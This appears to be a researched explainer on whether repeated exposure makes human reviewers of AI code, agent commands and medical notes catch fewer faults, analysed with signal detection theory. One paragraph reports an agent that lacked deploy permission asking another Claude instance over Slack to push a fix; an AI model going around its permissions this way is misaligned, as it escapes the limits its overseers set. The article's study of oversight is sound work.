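# Does familiarity make human reviewers of AI outputs miss more faults?

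## What is reviewer familiarity, and what would it mean for review to get worse?

Reviewer familiarity is a reviewer's prior experience with the subject of the work or with whoever produced it. An auditor on her fifth visit to the same company has it, and so does an editor who has handled one columnist for years. People who review AI outputs can gain it quickly, because one reviewer may read hundreds of outputs from a single model within months. They could get better at finding faults as they learn where the model tends to go wrong, but they could also get worse, because most of what they see is fine and they may gradually stop looking closely.

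Organisations rely on these reviewers to catch faults that automated checks miss, so the direction and size of the effect matter in practice. But both "familiarity" and "worse review" need defining first. "Familiarity" covers several things that happen to a reviewer at the same time, and a reviewer can look more lenient when only the material she reviews has changed.

### Who reviews AI outputs, and how

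The best-documented reviewing happens in software. An engineer who wants to change a product's code base (all of its source code) opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line against the existing code. In code review, a colleague reads the change, may comment on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for corrections. Engineers merge the change into the code base only after this review. The procedure can stay the same when the change was written by a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands by itself, but the colleague is then judging a model's output.

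*How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post by Wang (2026) with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes how this works on one team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The team builds Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90 percent of the team's code. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent with no memory of the session that produced the change reads it. Once the request is open, the tests run again on several platforms. A group of agents searches for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate pass looks for security problems. A classifier then sorts the change by risk into one of three tiers, which require approval from no person, one person or two. Some parts of the code base always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version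 before it reaches everyone else, and the team can quickly undo a change that turns out badly.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. It measures human approvals, human comments and waiting time per pull request, and it tracks the rates of incidents and reverts (merged changes that someone later has to undo) for signs that it has cut human involvement too far. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. This is a good sign for the checks as a whole but weak evidence about the human reviewers, because a revert only happens once somebody has noticed the fault, and better tests or a better model would reduce reverts however carefully people read.

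The pattern is similar elsewhere in the company. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that people also check a sample of the changes that automated reviewers approved, weighted towards the risky ones. The main reason is the volume of code. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said that code output per engineer had grown 200 percent in a year, and that customers reported many pull requests were being skimmed when they needed a close reading.

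AI companies also employ people to review what their models have done. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that watch the company's internal agents, from probes on a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic for detecting misuse by customers, in which Claude adds a brief safety assessment to each conversation, including a priority score for human review. Contractors also chat with models and rate their answers in very large numbers. The Next Web reported 133 million contractor chats at Anthropic alone (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In medicine, clinicians read and correct model-drafted notes and patient messages before signing them.

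Reviewers in these jobs see problems at different rates. On the Claude Code team, automated checks remove most routine mistakes before a person looks, so the remaining faults are probably rarer and harder to see than the ones the model originally made. Monitoring systems send people the suspicious cases, so those reviewers see a far higher share of problems than the raw traffic contains. Because reviewers form habits from the cases they see, people reviewing the same model can develop different habits.

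### Knowing the material, knowing the producer, and being tired

Take an engineer who has maintained a payments module for three years. She has reviewed 400 pull requests from one coding model, and it is now late in the afternoon.

Her three years with the module have given her familiarity with the material. She can see that a tidy-looking change breaks a rounding rule that another file depends on, which a newcomer could miss. This kind of knowledge should help.

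Her exposure is the number of outputs from one producer that she has already reviewed, in this case 400. Her familiarity with the producer is what those reviews have taught her. Familiarity could make her reviews better or worse. She may have learned that the model writes tests that pass without testing anything, so she checks the tests first. Or she may have learned that the model is nearly always right, so she treats the 401st pull request as a formality. A fresh reviewer here means someone just as competent who has little or no exposure to the producer, not a beginner at the trade.

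The late-afternoon effect is tiredness. It would affect her just as much if she had never met the model before, and a night's sleep removes it without changing her exposure to the model. If her manager moved her to a different model's pull requests in the same module, her exposure would drop to zero and she would still know payments. If she moved to an unfamiliar module with the same model, her exposure would stay the same, but she would lose the use of what she knows about payments. So each of the three can, in principle, change without the others, and a remedy aimed at one may do nothing for another or make it worse. For example, rotating her off payments to cure overconfidence in the model would waste the knowledge that makes her useful.

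In ordinary working records, the two kinds of familiarity usually grow together. Wang says code review serves to spread understanding of the code across the team as well as to find faults, so every review adds a little to both kinds. Current staffing policy strengthens the link. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* contrasts an earlier practice, in which humans reviewed everything, with a newer one, in which they review where domain expertise is important. If a company sends the hard cases to its few experts, those experts will also gain exposure to the model faster than anyone else. A comparison of "experienced" with "inexperienced" reviewers would then mix a probable benefit with a possible harm, and could show no difference even if both were large.

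Familiarity with a model can also go out of date overnight, because its developer can replace it. Clinton recounts that after one model upgrade, an agent that diagnosed incidents and had no permission to deploy fixes contacted another Claude instance over Slack on its own initiative and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. What staff had learned about the old version's habits wouldn't have led them to expect it, so in that respect 400 reviews of an older model may be less useful than reviewers think.

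Tiredness and exposure are hardest to separate within one sitting. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people answer these requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

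That is a steep decline, and it's tempting to read it as familiarity at work. But a tester at the fifty-first request is more tired than one at the fifth and has also seen more harmless requests from the same model, and the experiment can't pull these apart. Each tester met just one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, who may have differed in how fast they click. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands either, and without one nobody can say whether the late testers saw the danger less clearly or had merely become readier to say yes. (The company published the result in support of replacing most of these requests with an automated check.)

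### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that she flags, and her false flag rate is the share of sound outputs that she flags. Judging a reviewer takes both rates, since one who flags everything has a perfect detection rate but doesn't help tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, converts the two rates into two more informative numbers. The theory assumes that each output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of sound outputs follows a bell curve, and her suspicion of faulty outputs follows a second bell curve of the same width but with a higher average. The curves overlap because some faulty outputs look fine and some sound ones look odd. The reviewer flags every output whose suspicion level is above a threshold. Sensitivity, written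 *d'*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves and measures how well she can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Strictness is how readily she flags when in doubt, and is measured by *c*, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to work out both quantities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are

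$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false flag rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(\text{detection rate}) + z(\text{false flag rate})\big]$$

The function *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion *p* into the point on a bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve's area below it, measured from the centre in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Half the area lies below the centre, so *z*(50%) is 0. About 97.7% lies below the point two standard deviations above the centre, so *z*(97.7%) is about 2 and, by symmetry, *z*(2.3%) is about −2.

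If a reviewer flags 10 percent of sound outputs, her threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the sound curve, because *z*(10%) is −1.28. If she also flags 70 percent of faulty outputs, the same threshold is 0.52 standard deviations below the centre of the faulty curve. The gap between the centres, *d'*, is the sum of these two distances, about 1.81. A higher *c* means a higher threshold and fewer flags, so *c* rises when the reviewer becomes less strict.

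The calculation fails at extreme rates. For example, a reviewer who catches every fault in a small batch has a detection rate of 100 percent, and *z*(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore adds one half to the number of faults caught and one to the number of faults present, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent. It adjusts false flags the same way, and still recommends pooling several batches because any one batch contains few faults.

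The measures *d'* and *c* also apply to automated overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses them to frame two hypotheses about language models that check other systems' recommendations. A long, rigorous-looking account of the reasoning might make errors harder to catch, which would lower *d'*. Or it might only make the overseer more inclined to reject, which would lower *c* and lead it to reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. A higher rejection rate in a model, or a higher approval rate in a human, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ability to spot errors has changed.

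### One reviewer, three possible histories

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. She flags 70 of the faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. That makes 160 flags, so she approves 84 percent of the outputs. Some months later, her approval rate has gone up. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| | Faulty outputs | Detection rate | False flag rate | *d'* | *c* | Approval rate | Faulty outputs approved |
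| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 84% | 30 |
| Strictness falls | 100 | 56% | 5% | 1.81 | 0.74 | 90% | 44 |
| Sensitivity falls | 100 | 56% | 10% | 1.44 | 0.56 | 85% | 44 |
| The model improves | 40 | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 88% | 12 |

If she has become less strict, she can still tell good work from bad as well as before, but she accepts more outputs when she is unsure. Her false flags halve, to 45, but she misses 14 more faults.

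If her sensitivity has fallen, she misses the same 44 faults but still flags 90 sound outputs. Her *c* also changes, even though she treats sound outputs exactly as before, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which shifts when the curves move closer together. A change in *c* therefore has to be read alongside the two raw rates. If she were told to be stricter, she could get back to 70 percent detection, but with a *d'* of 1.44 she would have to flag about 18 percent of sound outputs, or 161 instead of 90.

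If the model has improved, nothing about her has changed at all. There are simply fewer faults to flag.

The approval rate rises in every case, and the size of the rise doesn't identify the cause. A better model raises it by four points, while a real loss of sensitivity raises it by little more than one. This limits what we can learn from approval rates, the easiest evidence to collect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved more AI-written pull requests as they gained experience, but it had no direct measure of whether the code had improved.

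### When catching a smaller share is the right thing to do

A fall in the detection rate doesn't always mean that review has got worse. This matters for AI because models keep improving.

How strict a reviewer ought to be depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the threshold with the best expected value:

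$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{\text{value of passing sound work} + \text{cost of a false flag}}{\text{value of a catch} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

Here β* is how many times more likely a given degree of suspicion must be among faulty outputs than among sound ones to justify a flag. In the example, the reviewer starts with a threshold β of about 2. Assume this was the right level when sound outputs outnumbered faulty ones nine to one, which means the right call on a faulty output is worth about four and a half times the right call on a sound one. Now suppose the model improves, so that only 40 outputs in 1,000 are faulty and sound outputs outnumber faulty ones 24 to one. If the stakes stay the same, the best β rises to about 5.3. A reviewer with the same *d'* of 1.81 who used this threshold would flag about 3.4 percent of sound outputs and 49 percent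 of faulty ones.

So her detection rate would drop from 70 percent to about half, her approval rate would rise to about 95 percent, and she would still be doing her job properly. With her old threshold, she would have missed 12 faults and raised 96 false flags. With the relaxed one, she would miss 20 and raise 33, which is the better trade-off under the assumed stakes. If one miss could be catastrophic, following the rule might mean not relaxing at all. The paper therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, which allows for some leniency when the producer has proved reliable.

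All this assumes that the reviewer knows how often the model goes wrong, but her own experience is a poor guide to that because she takes the faults she misses for sound outputs. If she starts missing more, the model will seem to have improved, and she may relax further as a result.

If a reviewer's sensitivity falls, she is less able to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and so she is worse at reviewing whatever the stakes. A fall in strictness makes her worse only when it goes further than the fault rate and the consequences of mistakes justify.

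### The comparison that would answer the question

The direct test is to give immersed and fresh reviewers the same outputs, containing faults the experimenters already know about. These could be planted errors or real ones discovered later. Because both groups review the same outputs, an improving model can't explain a difference in how many faults they catch. The groups should know the material equally well and work at the same time of day, so that they differ mainly in their exposure to the producer. Assigning that exposure at random would be better still, because people who stay with one model for months may differ from other reviewers in other ways.

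The experimenters would then need to record how often reviewers flag sound outputs, as well as how often they catch faults. If the fresh reviewers flagged 70 percent of the faults and 10 percent of the sound outputs, while the immersed ones flagged 56 percent and 5 percent, exposure would have made people more lenient but no worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. If the immersed reviewers caught 56 percent of the faults but still flagged 10 percent of the sound outputs, exposure would have made them worse at telling the two apart.

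## Do people who keep reviewing AI outputs scrutinise them less?

Nobody appears to have run that comparison on people who have spent months reviewing one model. Most of the evidence is records of what reviewers did over time, and most of those come from software. They suggest that people approve more AI work as they gain experience with it. It is much harder to tell whether people also look at the work less closely, because the records don't show which faults reviewers missed.

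### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The main source is AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted on the code-hosting site GitHub. *VeeReview* (2026), which samples from AIDev, reports that the dataset contains 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code produced the pull requests. A curated subset covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 of the more popular repositories.

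Yu and colleagues studied the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten AI pull requests between January and July 2025, submitting 11,429 reviews in total. Reviewers on GitHub can approve a pull request, request changes, or comment without giving a verdict. The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and compared the first half with the second.

In the early halves, 30.1 percent of reviews ended in approval, compared with 36.8 percent in the late halves. A shift of that size across 400 people is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only 52 percent of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so and 20 percent didn't change. The researchers also divided the reviews into tenths by experience, and approvals rose from 27.9 percent of the first tenth to 42.4 percent of the last. This gap is wider because it compares the two ends, while each half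 averages over everything in it.

Requests for changes fell from 11.2 percent of reviews in the first tenth to 5.6 percent in the last. Yu and colleagues give the same two figures for the first and second halves, which looks like a mistake, since their table averages about 8.9 percent over the first five tenths and 6.7 percent over the last five. Reviews that commented without approving or requesting changes fell from 61 percent to 52 percent. That decline accounts for about three fifths of the rise in approvals, and the decline in requests for changes accounts for the other two fifths.

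That matters because the approval rate is calculated per review, and one pull request can go through several reviews. Suppose a reviewer handles ten pull requests in each of two periods and eventually approves them all. If each takes two rounds of comments before approval in the first period, ten of her 30 reviews are approvals, or 33 percent. If the agent needs only one round in the second, ten of her 20 reviews are approvals, or 50 percent. Her approval rate rises by 17 points even though she approved every pull request in both periods. Yu and colleagues don't report how many rounds each pull request took, so some of the rise they found could come from fewer rounds of comments.

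Most of these people also had much less exposure than someone who reads one model's work every day. The median reviewer submitted 17 reviews, so a typical "late" half begins at around the ninth. Only 52 people submitted 50 or more. The main analysis also counts reviews of all the agents together, so it measures exposure to AI code in general. Someone who reviewed Copilot ten times and then switched to Devin would count as experienced on her eleventh review, even though she had never seen Devin's work.

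Yu and colleagues break the result down by agent, for people with at least five reviews of that agent. The confidence interval in the table is the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data.

| Agent | Reviewers | Early approval rate | Change in late half (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
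| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. For the other three agents, there may have been no change, or a rise nearly as large as Copilot's. The intervals overlap too much to show that people relax with only some of the agents.

Among people who reviewed more than one agent, the average rise was 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. Cursor fell by 10.3 points, based on only ten reviewers. Yu and colleagues take the similarity of the three rises as a sign that the change lies in the reviewer, not in any single agent's code. The rises would also be similar if all three agents had improved at about the same pace.

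### Better code, a longer queue or less attention?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserve more trust, approved things to get through a growing backlog, or become used to harmless changes and stopped inspecting them properly. The researchers favour the last explanation, habituation, and see growing workload as a contributing cause.

Earned trust is hard to rule out because the study didn't measure code quality, and the developers of all four agents updated them during 2025. Better code would raise approvals even if the reviewers hadn't changed. Yu and colleagues point out that the median size of the pull requests stayed flat, so the later ones weren't simply smaller, but size doesn't show whether the code was correct.

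They also try to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicts approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. More experience was associated with more approval for 65 percent of reviewers, while a later date was for only 46 percent. This is some evidence that approval rises with a reviewer's own experience and not just with time. But each person's experience increases as time passes, so the model can distinguish the two effects only when the pace of reviewing changes, such as when a burst of reviews in one week is followed by a quiet month. 17 reviews provide little data for this. The model also treats the effect of the date as a steady trend, so it could miss a jump in quality on the day a developer released a new version.

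The comparison with human-written code is more useful. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same repositories, and 728 people had reviewed both human and AI pull requests. In January 2025 the approval rate was 30.7 percent for AI pull requests and 37.8 percent for human ones. By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the AI rate was about ten points higher. In July the rates were 41.7 percent for AI and 22.2 percent for human pull requests, although the human figure is based on only 207 reviews.

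Approvals of human-written code fell by almost nine points while approvals of AI code rose, which counts against the idea that reviewers became more lenient about everything. But the comparison doesn't separate habituation from better agents, because either would raise approvals of AI code without affecting approvals of human code. It also uses monthly averages across a changing group of people; only 26 reviewers had enough AI reviews in both periods for a comparison within individuals. And nobody has explained the fall in human approvals, which shows that approval rates in these repositories can change a good deal for other reasons.

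The January gap suggests that reviewers were warier of AI code at first, and in 2026 many still were. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version than the human one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 more. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation. The gap did not clearly vary with years of code review experience. If reviewers start out too suspicious of AI code, part of the rise in approvals may be an improvement, because they send back fewer sound changes.

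The main evidence for workload is waiting time. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late ones. This includes time before the reviewer started reading, so a 30-second approval after a 13-hour wait can look the same as an afternoon of careful study. The longer waits could reflect a growing backlog, but also agents submitting more work overnight or reviewers deciding that AI pull requests can wait. Slower reviews were hardly more likely to end in approval (a correlation of 0.08, which could easily be chance). A better test would need the number of pull requests waiting for each reviewer at the time, which the study doesn't have.

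The main evidence for habituation is that people wrote less. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The words in those comments fell from 18.6 to 13.5 per review. People whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.556). Yu and colleagues argue that someone who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply.

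The argument uses comments as a measure of scrutiny, but they are a poor one because a careful reviewer of a flawless change has nothing to write. Even a direct measure of effort wouldn't show whether the reviewers' trust was deserved, because spending less time looking for faults may be sensible if faults have become rarer.

Another problem is that a rise in approvals lowers the average number of comments by itself, because approvals usually have fewer comments than other reviews. In the extreme case where approvals have none, the 72.1 percent of reviews in the first tenth that weren't approvals must have averaged 1.01 ÷ 0.721, or about 1.40 comments each. In the last tenth, only 57.6 percent weren't approvals. At the same rate, the overall average would be 0.81, very close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. If approvals had 0.3 comments each, the average would be 0.87, and the rise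 in approvals would still account for about two thirds of the fall.

So the decline in comments may mostly reflect the rise in approvals, and the correlation between the two has the same weakness. Checking this would require the number of comments on approved pull requests alone, early and late, which the study doesn't give. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers based on the pattern, but they accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents had really improved.

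### Fewer comments of the same kind

If reviewers were getting careless, their comments might become vaguer, perhaps before their decisions changed. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, using four measures of wording on 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers.

| Measure | What it captures | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical diversity | How far a text runs before its words start to repeat | 38.0 | 39.3 |
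| Entropy | How varied the words within a comment are, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Mentions of files, lines and names in the code, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructive specificity | Share of comments that ask something, call for an action or include code | 0.733 | 0.707 |

None of the four shows a steady trend, and the same is true for longer comments alone. The average comment had 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. Together with the earlier paper, this means that reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as long and as specific as before. This is some evidence that their comments did not become emptier. It is consistent with reviewers finding less to object to, either because less was wrong or because they were missing more.

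The researchers then asked whether approvals or comment wording changed first. They used Granger causality, which tests whether adding the past values of one series improves forecasts of another made from its own past. They divided the reviews into 50 steps of experience and looked one to four steps ahead. Changes in the approval rate helped to forecast later changes in technical specificity at all four distances. The reverse effect looked significant at only one distance, and was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. These results don't show that approvals caused the changes in wording. Technical specificity also had no overall trend, so the approval rate helped to forecast only fluctuations around a steady level. Still, the results suggest that comment wording would be a poor early warning, because approvals usually change first.

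A different method did detect a change. The researchers used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with similar comments close together. For a typical reviewer, early and late comments were an average distance of 0.444 apart, compared with 0.330 when the same comments were split at random. But the direction of the change differed between reviewers. A reviewer who switched from the login page to the database would also write about different things, so the method can't show whether the change is for the worse. A classifier built on these distances predicted whether a batch of five comments came from the later part of a reviewer's history. It scored 0.74 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.71 for labelling every batch "late".

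*Beyond Lexical Metrics* also finds that approvals rose, but it isn't an independent replication, because it has the same lead author as the first paper and uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews. The first paper reported that approvals of human-written pull requests fell, whereas the follow-up describes no directional change. Yu and colleagues add that defects found after merging would be the cleanest test, but AIDev doesn't include them.

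### What counts as a human review

All of this assumes that a recorded review is a person's judgement of some code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the records for the 33,596 AI pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They found that 61 percent had no recorded review. Agents alone had reviewed another 23 percent, and people had taken some visible part in the remaining 16 percent.

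Duma and colleagues couldn't tell an approval given without a written comment from no review at all, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. Some of those pull requests may have been reviewed. Yu and colleagues use reviews with a recorded outcome, which include approvals without comments. If habituation leads people to approve without commenting, this would appear as a lack of review in Duma and colleagues' data and as a rise in approvals in Yu and colleagues' data.

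*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started from 11,048 closed AI pull requests, also from AIDev, in repositories with at least 500 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). It dropped those without any human comment and classed the remaining 9,799, or 89 percent, as human-reviewed. Finished pull requests in better-known projects are likely to get more human attention, but differences in what each study counts as human review probably also explain much of the gap between 16 and 89 percent.

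Duma and colleagues classified the human comments on AI pull requests and found that 28 percent were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, and 7 percent dealt with automated tools. They labelled the other 65 percent human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism, because they couldn't reliably separate the two. In repositories with both AI and human pull requests, instructions to agents made up 26 percent of the human comments on AI code and under 2 percent of those on human code. People visibly took part in roughly 30 percent of each kind of pull request, so at least in this snapshot they weren't neglecting AI pull requests in favour of their colleagues'.

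The rise in approvals may have another explanation. A reviewer who gives an agent instructions is also its operator, and operators get better with practice. A maintainer may learn which tasks the agent handles well and how to describe them, so that the pull requests she reviews contain fewer faults. Her approval rate would then rise with her own experience rather than with calendar time, which is the pattern Yu and colleagues found, even if she read every line as carefully as before. Nobody has tested this on AIDev, but a reasonable start would be to compare people who review pull requests they asked for with people who review pull requests others asked for.

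More recently, it has also become unsafe to assume that a person gave the approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a start-up that makes credit-analysis software. From 3 October, the company's engineers and agents merged 263 changes into the main branch, all with an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. Sometimes the lead had already made the decision and the agent only submitted it, and sometimes the lead left the decision to the agent, but no record shows which was which. Changes in that account's approval rate over time could therefore reflect the lead's habits or how much the lead had delegated. AIDev's reviews date from the first seven months of 2025, when this was probably less common, but it will be a serious problem for anyone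 who repeats the study on newer data.

### From approving each step to stepping in

Data from Claude Code provide the best evidence that experienced people may supervise differently without caring less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who started using the tool after 19 September 2025. They could approve each action before Claude took it or turn on full auto-approve, which let Claude proceed without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned it on in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

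More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, which suggests they hadn't simply given up on review. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted it on 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

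This reading is plausible because the two methods of review are recorded differently. A new user who spots a bad command can refuse it when asked for approval, so she has no reason to interrupt. An experienced user on auto-approve never gets the request, so she can only stop the command by interrupting. Her approval rate would make her look negligent even if both users had caught the same mistake.

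For the same reason, the rise in interruptions does not by itself show that experienced users are more watchful. Some of the rise would occur as people switched from refusing actions to interrupting them, even if they had become less watchful overall. Adding refusals to interruptions would show whether experienced users step in more often, but Anthropic does not give that total. Not every interruption catches a fault, either. In a sample of 500,000, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default setting at the time asked for approval of each action, so newcomers started with that method whether or not they preferred it. People who dislike a tool rarely reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group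 over-represents those who trusted it from early on.

Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, intervened less over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Since interventions fell as the work improved, the number of interventions is about as ambiguous a measure of scrutiny as an approval rate.

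How much people push back also depends heavily on what they are looking at. In its August announcement about auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Most commands are routine, and people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as for errors, so the two rates aren't a measure of care. But the same tool produces both, and if familiarity with it led people to wave everything through, they would hardly turn down two plans in five. Whatever wears off seems to wear off unevenly, and perhaps fastest on small, frequent requests that are nearly always fine. (The company's test with a planted dangerous command used requests of exactly that sort.)

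### Doctors' notes and a test with planted defects

Outside software, the closest parallel is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words and signed 15 percent of the notes without edits. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2 to 69 percent of words changed. Because doctors differ so much, we would learn very little from comparing experienced users with a separate group of beginners. Only a study that follows the same doctors over time would help.

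Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared the time each clinician spent on AI-drafted and ordinary notes across 14 emergency departments. Clinicians spent about as long editing an AI-drafted note as finishing an ordinary one. The median difference was 0.17 minutes, with a confidence interval from a minute less to a minute and a half more. That is mildly reassuring about effort, but answering the question here would require comparing each clinician's early AI notes with later ones.

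Physicians seem to leave more of an AI scribe's text unchanged as the months pass, much as reviewers on GitHub approve more. The reason is just as uncertain. Physicians may be reading less carefully, or they may have learned to run consultations in a way that gives the scribe better material. To tell these apart, a study would have to count the errors in signed notes and compare them with how long each physician had used the scribe. No such study appears to have been published.

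There also appears to be no experiment in which immersed and fresh reviewers check the same AI outputs with known faults. The closest is a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, in which Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with the help of a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automated checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

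The 36 participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 percent. How often they delegated work to AI agents in daily life made no detectable difference to their success. Success did rise with Python skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones. The study therefore gives no sign that regular users of agents are worse at catching faults, but it isn't strong evidence that they are just as good. With so few people, only a correlation of about 0.33 or more would be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate harm. Participants also rated their own experience, which was with agents in general, and none had spent months on the output of the particular agent they were checking.

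Participants' confidence in their own checking was a poor guide to the result. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their success rate rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had fared. Participants got practice and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But more time with the agent didn't make these participants worse when it came with feedback, which reviewers at work usually don't get.

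In earlier interviews with 12 other people who use AI regularly, Dissanayake and colleagues heard several accounts of lapsed checking. One person had examined the system's work closely at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Participants in the experiment may have lapsed in a similar way within minutes. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The gap remained after an adjustment for the tasks, which differed in difficulty, but its size is very uncertain because those 11 attempts came from only six people.

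## Why might repeated exposure make a reviewer miss more?

Lapses that begin within minutes and approval rates that rise gradually over months may have different causes. Psychologists studied both long before anyone reviewed AI outputs, mostly using security warnings, flight simulators, X-ray images and printed text. Their experiments suggest five reasons why repeated checking might make a reviewer miss more faults: habituation, automation complacency, the rarity of faults, familiarity with the text, and a sensible decision to check less. Several can operate at once, but they need different remedies.

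### Tuning out what looks the same

Habituation means responding less to something after repeated exposure. On the usual account, the brain forms a model of a thing when it first appears, compares later appearances with that model, and responds less when they match. This is involuntary and starts early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning.

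In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people on five consecutive days while showing them pictures of warnings, each four times a day. Participants' eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers mixed in new images every day and used the response to those as a baseline.

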